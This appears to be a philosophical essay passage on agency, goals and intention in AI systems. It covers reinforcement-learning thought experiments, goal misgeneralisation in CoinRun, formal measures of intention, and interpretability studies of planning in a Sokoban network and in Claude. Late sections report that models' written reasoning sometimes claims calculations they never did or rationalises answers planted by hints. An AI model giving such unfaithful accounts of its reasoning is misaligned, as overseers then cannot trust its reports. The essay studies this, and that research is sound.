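The rats might also succeed for some reason other than a belief that pressing the lever causes pellets to arrive. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes what the rat learns as an association between action and outcome, whereas de Wit and colleagues call it knowledge. An association might just bring the pellets to mind when the rat is about to press, and its disgust would then stop it. A rat that believed pressing *causes* pellets to arrive should be able to use that belief in other ways. If it disliked the pellets enough, it might, for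 example, try to keep another rat away from the lever. Neither of the standard tests requires anything like this. For Dennett, that would hardly matter as long as we can predict the rat's pressing by attributing a belief and a desire to it. In these experiments we can, at least until the rat has had too much practice.

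## A reinforcement-learning agent in a small simulated world

A programmer can copy a simulated agent and give each copy a different test, whereas a rat takes what it learned in one test into the next. Many simulated agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a training procedure makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. The reward is a number that the programmer's code calculates, such as a point for each game won. Training produces a learned policy, a mapping from observations to actions that no programmer wrote.

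Imagine a simulated world in which a ball rolls down a track towards a bin. In 90 of 100 runs it gets there unaided. In the other 10 it drifts off course, a lamp beside the track turns from green to red, and the agent pulls a lever that pushes the ball back into line. The lamp then turns green again and the ball drops into the bin. A ball in the bin earns 1 point and each pull loses 0.2 points. An agent that never pulled the lever would average 0.9 points a run, and one that pulled it in every run would average 0.8. The fallback policy, pulling the lever only when the ball drifts, averages 0.98, so we should expect successful training to produce it.

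### Learning with and without a model

Reinforcement learning can be model-free or model-based. In a simple model-free method, the agent stores an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Suppose its estimate for pulling under a red lamp starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new result. If each successful pull brings a reward of 0.8, the estimate is 0.08 after one successful pull, 0.152 after two, and close to 0.8 after many. The estimate contains no information about why pulling brings reward.

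A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions. It predicts that a pull will straighten the ball's course, that the ball will then reach the bin, and that this will earn a point. It then compares this with what it predicts will happen if it waits.

The difference shows if the programmer stops rewarding balls in the bin. A model-based agent that learns of the change stops pulling at once. The model-free agent has to find out by pulling, and each pull now earns −0.2. If its estimate starts at 0.8 and still moves a tenth of the way toward the latest reward with each pull, it takes 16 pulls to fall below 0, the reward for waiting. Until then the agent behaves like the overtrained rats that kept pressing after the illness. If its estimates were frozen when training ended, the agent will keep pulling indefinitely.

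The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead through a model can have a kind of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons. However, "model-free" describes how an agent learned and doesn't settle what it computes. Many modern agents use a large neural network instead of a table of estimates, which makes it much harder to tell what they have learned to take into account.

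### Three policies that behave alike

At least three policies would behave identically in all 100 runs. The bin policy aims to get the ball into the bin. The red policy pulls the usual lever whenever the lamp is red and aims at nothing further. The green policy aims to keep the lamp green, and pulls the lever to turn it green again. All three average 0.98 points, so training on this reward would not favour one over another.

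Suppose the agent can see the ball, the lamp and the levers, and learns of any change before it acts. The table shows what each policy would do in five new situations.

| Situation | Bin policy | Red policy | Green policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is red but the ball is on course | Waits | Pulls | Pulls if it expects this to turn the lamp green |
| The lamp is green but the ball is drifting | Pulls | Waits | Waits |
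| The ball is drifting, the lamp is red and the usual lever is dead, but another works | Uses the other lever | Pulls the dead lever | Uses the other lever |
| A funnel will guide any stray ball into the bin, but the lamp still turns red | Waits | Pulls | Pulls |
| The ball drifts and the lamp turns red, but a ball in the bin no longer earns a point | Stops pulling if it works from the current reward, and otherwise pulls | Pulls | Pulls |

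Two of these tests are enough to tell the policies apart. If the ball drifts while the lamp is green, only the bin policy pulls the lever. The red policy is the only one that keeps pulling the lever after it stops working. More runs of the original kind wouldn't help, because the lamp would still turn red exactly when the ball drifted.

The tests depend on what the agent can observe. An agent that aimed to get the ball into the bin but could see only the lamp would wait while the lamp was green, even if the ball was drifting off course, just as the red policy does. It would also pull when the lamp was red, even if the ball was on course. We might then conclude that it didn't care about the ball, when the lamp was its only way of knowing where the ball was.

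The last row is the hardest to interpret. The rats' illness changed how much they valued the pellets, but deleting a line from the reward code may only change how much the programmer values the ball. The agent may never have observed the reward, even though the reward shaped its policy. If training has given it the goal of getting the ball into the bin, it may pursue that goal even after the reward is removed. An agent that stops pulling is sensitive to the reward, but one that continues may be following a habit or still pursuing that goal.

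### The coin at the end of the level

Real agents have learned the wrong policy in a similar way. In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game introduced in 2019, an agent must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent normally starts at the left end of a level, and the coin is always at the right end. Ward and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which Lauro Langosco and others moved the coin after training. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

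Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend. In training, the coin and the end of the level were found together, just as the red lamp and the drifting ball were. Agents that trained on levels with coins in many different places learned to go for the coin.

The same remedy should work for the ball. Suppose the lamp fails to turn red in half of the runs where the ball drifts. The bin policy still averages 0.98 points, but the red and green policies now each miss 5 balls in 100 and average 0.94. The reward then favours the bin policy over those two. It still doesn't favour the bin policy over, say, a policy of moving the ball to the spot where the bin happens to stand, unless the bin also moves during training.

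### Changing what the lever does

The table compares policies we have already described, but usually we don't know what an agent is aiming at. Several researchers have tried to define agents, intentions and goals precisely enough to find out by experiment.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast a firm, which would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock blocks the pipe as well as any agent could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

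To apply this to the ball, we could rewire the lever so that pulling it knocks the ball off the track. An agent trained in the rewired world would learn not to pull. But if we froze the red policy after training and then rewired the lever, the policy would keep pulling and knock the ball off each time. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They treat thermostats the same way. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would do that.

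The definition therefore can't distinguish between the three frozen policies. Whichever one it produces, the training process adapts to whatever gets the ball into the bin, because that earns reward. Concluding from this that the agent's goal is to get the ball into the bin is like concluding that the generator's goal is to light the wards because the hospital bought it for that purpose.

A frozen bin policy that uses the second lever when it sees that the first is dead is a less clear case. It could be described as adapting to a change in what its actions do, but a single fixed mapping can include one response to a working lever and another to a broken one, so the policy itself need not have changed. A model-based agent that kept updating its model and using it to make new choices would more plausibly count as an agent without its training process.

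Kenton and colleagues also describe a test for whether an agent values something for itself or only as a means. The experimenter stops the thing from having its usual effects and checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how it comes about. They imagine a mouse on slippery ice, with cheese probably to its right. The mouse normally adapts to how often it slips to the wrong side. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means.

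Similarly, we could put a lid on the bin so that the ball can't get in, wherever it rolls. An agent that wanted the ball in the bin would then no longer care whether the lever could straighten the ball's course, but one that wanted a straight course for its own sake would still switch levers if one broke. Both agents would have straightened the ball's course in all 10 of the original runs where it drifted.

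### Guaranteeing the outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) says, roughly, that an agent who performs an act intends an outcome if they wouldn't have performed the act had it had no effect on whether the outcome occurred. An act can have no effect because the outcome would fail either way or because it would occur either way, so the definition covers both the removal question and the redundancy question. To predict what the agent would have done, the paper assumes that it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the results, weighted by their probabilities. An agent with the bin policy wouldn't accept the 0.2 penalty for a pull that made no difference to the ball, so it intends to get the ball into the bin.

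Ward and colleagues build on this definition but use only the redundancy question. In a run where the ball drifts, pulling earns 0.8 and waiting earns 0. If the ball were guaranteed to reach the bin, waiting would earn 1, which is at least as good as pulling, so the agent pulls in order to get the ball into the bin. If only the green lamp were guaranteed, waiting would still earn 0, so an agent that cares about points doesn't intend to turn the lamp green.

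They prove that, under their definition, an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever policy it followed. In 90 of the 100 runs, the ball is already on course. As long as the agent can only push the ball into line, the ball will reach the bin in those runs whether the agent pulls or waits. So under their definition the agent intentionally gets the ball into the bin in only the other 10 runs, although it has the same policy throughout. Frankfurt, by contrast, held that his driver guides the car all the way down the hill even if he never touches the wheel.

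Ward and colleagues think this is the right result. They imagine an algorithm that gets a reward whenever someone watches a video it recommends. If a viewer falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm still gets its reward, but it didn't intentionally cause the viewer to "watch". They criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending an outcome because it can imply that an agent intends something it can't influence. But we can accept Ward and colleagues' result about what the agent causes and still say that its goal in all 100 runs is for the ball to be in the bin.

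We rarely know a trained agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always maximises expected utility and changes its policy only to gain more utility. With the funnel in place, an agent with the bin policy stops pulling and agents with the other two policies don't, so by this test only the first agent intended to get the ball into the bin.

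The researchers apply the test to CoinRun. They trained one agent with coins only at the end of the level. When the coin was right in front of this agent, it still headed for the end, so they conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin. They acknowledge that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes, and that their result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent to run to the end.

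Guaranteeing an outcome can also remove whatever triggers the behaviour. If we keep the lamp green, an agent with either the green policy or the red policy will not pull. The agent with the red policy doesn't pull only because it never sees a red lamp, but an onlooker might conclude that it had intended to keep the lamp green. A better test would let the lamp turn red and guarantee that it turns green again by itself after two seconds. An agent with the green policy would then wait, while one with the red policy would still pull.

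Ward and colleagues encountered a similar problem with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one exchange, a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change in advice as evidence that the model had intended to get him to seek help.

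In another exchange, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. By the same reasoning, it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognised the instructions until he named the explosive. It may instead have recognised them from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm once he named the explosive. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that he would know how to make C-4.

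### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if this helps us to predict it. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. The assumption alone doesn't tell us how competent the agent is, so they consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's behaviour. With n possible actions and one decision, the score is

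average of [log(probability predicted for the action taken) − log(1/n)].

They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on one side or the other. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score is 0 if the mouse chooses at random or can't affect whether it gets the cheese.

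The agent in the ball world never lets a ball miss the bin, yet it averages a score of just 0.07 if the utility function counts only whether the ball reaches the bin. In the 90 runs where the ball stays on course, pulling and waiting are equally good, so we can predict the agent's choice no better than by tossing a coin, and each run scores 0. In the other 10, we can predict the pull with certainty, and each run scores 0.69. If the utility function also includes a penalty for pulling, we can predict that the agent will wait in the 90 runs, and the average rises to 0.69.

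MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the goal area in steps, from one square to four along each of two edges, and worked out the best policy for each size. These policies' score for reaching the area fell as the task became easier. They explain that when many policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to do it. The same reasoning accounts for the low score for the ball, which usually reaches the bin whatever the agent does.

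An agent that never pulls also scores 0.07 for the ball in the bin. The measure doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from preventing it, and we can predict this agent's behaviour when the ball drifts by supposing that it wants the ball to miss. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. The agent that never pulls would then score −0.07, since it gets 90 balls in the bin and an agent that pulled at random would get 95.

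The measure doesn't separate the bin policy from the green policy either. In the original 100 runs, the ball reaches the bin exactly when the lamp ends up green, so both outcomes predict the agent's actions equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept that an outcome can score highly just because it occurs alongside the agent's real goal. They suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish the two, since a real goal should still predict what the agent does when circumstances change.

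### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted a way to judge whether a self-driving car had hit a pedestrian intentionally. They note that older programs often had explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, partly inspired by Bratman, so an investigator could read the intentions in the code. Since that isn't possible for most learned policies, they compare what the agent achieved with what it could have achieved. If P is the probability that the outcome occurs under the agent's policy, the intention quotient is

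(P − lowest achievable P) / (highest achievable P − lowest achievable P).

The denominator, called the scope of agency, is how much difference the agent could make. At the start of a run, the probability that the ball will reach the bin is 0.9 if the agent never pulls and 1 if it always pulls when needed, so the scope of agency is 0.1. The fallback policy has a quotient of (1 − 0.9)/0.1, or 1, and the policy of never pulling has a quotient of 0.

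Once the ball is safely past the last place where it could drift, the highest and lowest achievable probabilities are both 1, so the quotient is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This is reasonable, because nothing the agent does after that can be evidence about whether it wants the ball in the bin. Cano Córdoba and colleagues handle such cases by giving more weight to moments when the agent has more influence, and drawing no conclusion if its average scope of agency is below a threshold.

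But an agent can also score highly by doing nothing. Suppose the world has another lever that knocks the ball off the track. The lowest achievable probability is now 0, so the policy of never touching either lever has a quotient of (0.9 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 0.9. If the threshold for intentional behaviour is 0.8, this score would count as evidence that the agent intends to get the ball into the bin. An object that cannot act would score the same. Most of the agent's score comes from not knocking away a ball that was likely to reach the bin anyway.

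One solution is to leave sabotage out of the comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues let the investigator exclude unreasonable policies, such as a car stopping when nobody is near. If we exclude knocking the ball off the track, the inert agent's quotient goes back to 0. But then the quotient is 0 or 0.9 depending on which policies we choose, and we need a reason for that choice that doesn't assume what the agent wants.

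A run where the ball drifts would be a better test. Once the lamp is red, the inert agent's quotient is 0 and the fallback policy's is 1, even if sabotage is possible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate similar scenarios, such as one where the pedestrian is visible earlier, but only if the original case is inconclusive. An investigator who started with an unaided run might get a high score for the inert agent straight away and never look at a drifting ball.

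*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the quotient as a tool for determining responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm. A high score in such a case could count heavily against someone. The red policy also has a quotient of 1 for the ball in the original runs, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent was aiming at the outcome under investigation.

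### The objection that everything maximises something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives it a point for every twitch. The red policy maximises a function that gives a point for each pull under a red lamp and each wait under a green one. If we can always find such a function, finding one is no evidence of a goal.

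MacDermott and colleagues reply that we should look at what an agent brings about rather than at its actions. They agree that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, so they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. If the utility function can refer only to where the ball ends up, we can't give the red policy points for pulling.

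This reply works for the twitching robot, provided that its twitches change nothing we measure. But it doesn't rule out every invented utility function, because we could also invent a strange function of the ball's positions. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative, which resembles the answer to the sceptic who kept adding clauses to the rule about laces. But in a world as small as the ball's, "pull when the lamp is red" is about as simple as "get the ball into the bin". Kenton and colleagues make a similar point against definitions of agency that require a goal to make the description of behaviour shorter. If an agent only ever chooses between two actions, we can already describe its behaviour briefly without mentioning a goal.

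Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to come from each of three sets: random policies, policies that are nearly optimal for random rewards, and policies that are nearly optimal for sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states or events. A reward for a ball in the bin is sparse, unlike a reward for every twitch. A policy that is four times as likely to come from the third set as from the first scores 4 on that comparison. This score is a likelihood ratio, like the one for the mother who repairs failed knots.

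Xu and Rivera tested the approach on 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They trained a classifier to tell random policies from optimal ones, and the most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent in the same state. Optimal policies did this less often. That clue could mislead us about an agent with a fallback policy, such as one guarding a ball already in the bin, which may have good reason to leave everything as it is until someone takes the ball out.

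### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system it models. They criticise Xu and Rivera as well as MacDermott and colleagues, and use variations on the example of the mouse and its cheese.

In one variation there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The equivalent in the ball world is a bin as wide as the room. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 if the mouse can't affect the result, but Rajcic and Søgaard say this means only that every possible behaviour is equally goal-directed.

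These cases seem to me a problem for anyone who takes the score to be a property of the mouse alone. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. We can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a room without any, just as we can't learn whether a mother cares about a knot while it holds. To find out, we could put the mouse in a room where its choices affect whether it gets cheese.

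Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how finely to describe goals is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. Similarly, the agent with the lever might be aiming to get a ball into the bin, to get this particular ball in, or to get it in within ten seconds. We can test some of these possibilities by swapping the ball or slowing it down, but we can always add another detail to the description.

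We don't need to settle every detail, though. If two descriptions lead to different predictions in a situation we care about, we can create that situation and see what the agent does. If their predictions never differ in such situations, it may not matter which description we choose. The score depends on which variables and which set of runs we use, but two people who make the same choices will calculate the same score. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and that doesn't make speed subjective. But we usually measure speed against the road, and Rajcic and Søgaard could fairly ask what the standard choice of variables and runs is here.

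They also object that the formal models usually contain only one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other does, and the calculations can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A second agent would complicate the ball world too. Suppose both agents want the ball in the bin, and each expects the other to pull the lever. Both might wait while the ball rolls past, and an onlooker could easily conclude that neither wanted it to go in.

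Tom Everitt and others have proposed a method that might help when an agent fails because of what it can't do. They first find out what the agent is capable of, then work out the best it could do with those abilities and compare this with what it does. This would distinguish an agent that can't see a ball from one that can tell the ball is drifting and can pull a lever, but lets the ball go. We couldn't tell from the comparison why it let the ball go. If it was waiting for another agent to act, what it expected that agent to do would matter as much as its own abilities.

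MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might reveal which variables it is directed towards, and that the answer might be more reliable in new situations than a score based on behaviour. For the ball, this would mean checking whether the network's choice depends on a representation of the bin or only on the colour of the lamp. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this would settle how finely to describe a goal, since a researcher who finds a representation of the bin still has to decide whether it stands for this bin or for any bin.

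## Neural networks found to hold plans

When a road closes, a satnav works out another route using a planner that its programmers wrote. The route is an explicit plan, a list of turns that the driver can read on the screen. A neural network can also learn to steer round an obstacle, but nobody wrote a planner into it, and its thousands or millions of numbers don't look like a list of turns. Its detour might come from a route it has just worked out, or from many separate responses learned in training. Watching the detour wouldn't show which, so researchers have started to look for plans inside the networks.

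### A network that plays Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network learned by a model-free method, without being given a model of the game. Yet networks of this design, which Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019, behave as if they plan. They outperform MuZero, a program that searches ahead through a model, and they solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few moves before they start. They might be planning, or they might just have a very large set of good learned habits. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions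 and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these sequences influence what it does.

The network has three layers, and the memory of each layer is an 8 by 8 grid with 32 numbers at each position. Bush and colleagues suspected that the numbers at a position were about the matching square of the board. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that weight the 32 numbers and add them up, to predict from which direction the player would next step onto each square and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right or never. The researchers took the correct answers from what the player went on to do in 3,000 games, and tested the probes on another 1,000.

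The probes have only 160 adjustable numbers each, so they are unlikely to succeed by solving the puzzle themselves. Probes trained on the board instead of the network's memory did far worse. When the researchers drew the memory-trained probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, although often with a few mistakes.

The routes improve with time, as they should if the network works them out. The network performs three rounds of computation per move. When the researchers made it stand still for five moves, the routes in its memory predicted its later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra rounds. In one set of levels, an obvious first push would block a corridor with another box at the far end. The network could solve at least half of these levels without standing still first when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it had to stand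 still for two moves when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. We would expect this if the network searched back from the far end one stretch at a time.

Bush and colleagues changed the routes to test whether they affect the player's moves. Each probe contains a pattern of 32 weights for each answer, and adding the pattern for "never" to the memory of a square should make the network plan to avoid that square. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box. Without any changes to its memory, the network took the short way. The researchers added the "never" pattern along the short way at every move and the pattern for a direction at the start of the long way. The table compares how often the player then solved the level by the long way with how often it did so when they added random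 patterns of similar size.

| Layer changed | Long path for the player | With random patterns | Long route for the box | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns' success varied widely between sets, but the gap is large, especially in layer 3. The researchers marked only the start of the long way, and in the examples they print, the network's memory then contained a route along the rest of it. This makes it hard to see the arrows as just a by-product of habits.

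### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues also disrupted the plans by adding a wall across a box's planned route after the first move. In all five of their examples, the arrows changed over the next few moves to form another route to the same target.

To someone watching only the board, the player's detour round the wall is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. An agent with a fallback policy for getting the box to the target would go round the wall, but so would a policy with no memory that picked a good move for whatever board it saw. With the wall in place, the board is just another Sokoban position.

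When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of their five examples and stayed on the longer route in the other two. (These are illustrations, so three in five isn't an estimated rate.) Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. Staying on the longer route suggests more strongly than the detours do that the network carried over a plan from earlier moves, since a policy with no memory would have no old route to stick to. We could check by giving the changed board to a fresh copy of the network. If the copy took the shorter route, the old plan would explain why the original didn't.

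Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a network that plays Sokoban repairs its plans. Certain channels of its memory store future moves, and the connections between them extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. The process that builds a route also removes the parts that lead nowhere, so the network doesn't seem to need a separate response to each kind of blockage.

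### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, but in a rhyming line the earlier words have to lead to one that rhymes. The model could improvise until it reaches the end and then find a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, does. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

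The researchers approximated parts of the model with 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable idea, and traced which features contributed to each word. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

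They then changed the model's activity. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green" there, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Injecting "green" at other points in the text had no such effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. That figure covers only injected words, so it doesn't measure how often the model finds another rhyme after losing the one it had prepared. They found prepared words in only about half the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always prepare one or because their features missed it.

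After researchers injected "rabbit" into the model, one of the published lines it wrote ended in "a timid hare". This suggests they injected something closer to the idea of a rabbit than to the word. Rajcic and Søgaard say no measure can settle this kind of detail, but the model's lines give some evidence in this case.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it", much as James's headless frog uses its other foot. This may not have been a repair, because "habit" was already active before the suppression and may have been the runner-up. When the researchers injected "green", the model did nothing to save the rhyme. But the injection may have replaced the goal of rhyming instead of obstructing it, just as persuading Terror Bomber to bomb a bridge would change his goal without testing whether he would follow the children. The failure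 to rhyme therefore doesn't show that the model never had that goal.

A better test of repair would leave "rabbit" in place and disturb the line. Researchers could insert a few awkward words in the middle that make "rabbit" an unlikely ending, then see whether the model steers back towards it. Lindsey and colleagues do show that the prepared word affects the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which leads into a comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

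Later work on other models has found mixed evidence of planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. However, when the researchers copied activity from one run of a model into another, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. This difference is unsurprising because anyone who reads "grab it" can already guess how the next line will sound, so a probe may detect only that the model has registered the end of the first line.

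*What’s the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's result, because strong steering may affect a model even at a point where it doesn't normally store anything it uses. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if some representation helps to cause both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, as when a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

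### Asking a model "Why?"

Unlike the Sokoban player, a language model can answer Anscombe's question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had got the result. Its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But one pathway in the model had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic in a different way.

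The model's explanation described steps it hadn't taken, whereas a person who carried the 1 would normally know that she had. This counts against practical knowledge. Ignorance of the mechanism alone wouldn't, since a person can know that she is raising her arm without knowing which muscles are contracting.

Anthropic also compared the reasoning that Claude writes out with what happens inside it. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude used the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps leading to it. Those steps would poorly explain why Claude gave that answer, because the hint determined it.

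*What's the plan?* cites similar findings from Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and, for newer reasoning models, from Chen and colleagues in 2025. When Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote explanations rationalising those answers. The paper concludes that a model must already have an answer in some form before it starts to rationalise it, so the explanation is good evidence that the model was writing towards a particular end, even though it is bad evidence of the model's reasons.

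Researchers can use a version of the removal question to test whether a model depends on its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is gone, the model probably didn't depend on it. The paper also describes a study in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were much more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the study used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints, looking for inconsistencies such as a model using different arguments to defend the same answer to two contradictory questions. It also found that models that think at length are generally more faithful, but not entirely.

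### Disowning a word

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) comes closer to what interested Anscombe. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later said the word had been an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, but injected a representation of bread into the model's activity from before that reply. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both versions, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activity. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and found the strongest signs of this in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

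This resembles practical knowledge in that the model doesn't rely only on reading what it wrote. But on Anscombe's view, a person's practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands, and the injected representation didn't cause the word "bread", which Lindsey had put there. The model seems instead to check whether its earlier state fits the word and to claim the word if it does. That is closer to Sarah Paul's theory, on which we infer what we are doing from what we intend. Even this comparison may be too generous, because a representation of bread isn't an intention to say "bread". Someone who was thinking about lunch and found that he had said "bread" might also assume that he had meant to.

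These abilities are unreliable. In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a concept and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named it only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open-source models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably say what it was, and they tended to make up common, concrete concepts. Noticing an anomaly falls well short of practical knowledge, because a person who knows what she is doing can say what it is.

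Combining this with the rhyming experiment would be more informative. Researchers could ask a model at the line break which word it will end the next line with, then replace the prepared word and ask again. If the model's answer changed with the prepared word, that would be better evidence that it can report its plans.

### How much of an intention the plans amount to

Bratman says that an intention guides what an agent does, gives it the problem of finding means, and rules out incompatible options. The interventions show that the plan guided behavior in both main cases, because changing the planned route or rhyme changed what the network did.

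There is also some evidence that having these plans leads the networks to look for ways to carry them out. The Sokoban network makes fewer mistakes about the boxes' routes than about the player's steps, and Bush and colleagues suspect that it plans the boxes' routes first and adds the player's steps where it needs them. This is like the woman who decides to visit her sister and works out how to travel later. Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of "like" to prepare for "rabbit" is a more modest example.

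It is much less clear that the plans rule out incompatible options. The Sokoban network sometimes planned to push two boxes onto the same target and then redirected one of them. But it was still forming its plan, whereas Terror Bomber's intention counts against the troop movement after he has settled on the raid. The network's failure to take a newly opened route looks more like a settled plan excluding an alternative, but the network may never have represented that alternative. In the couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, although only one could end the line. They may have been options under consideration, and the experiment doesn't show when, if ever, the model settled on one.

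The Sokoban network also formed routes on boards with no player. I find it hard to call these intentions, since nothing was there to carry them out. They seem more like what a person has when she sees how someone could solve a chess problem in the newspaper. All these plans are also short-lived, since the route has to last for one game and the rhyme for one line. A plan made in March to travel in June has to fit with everything else the traveller decides in between.

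### Whether inner plans are needed

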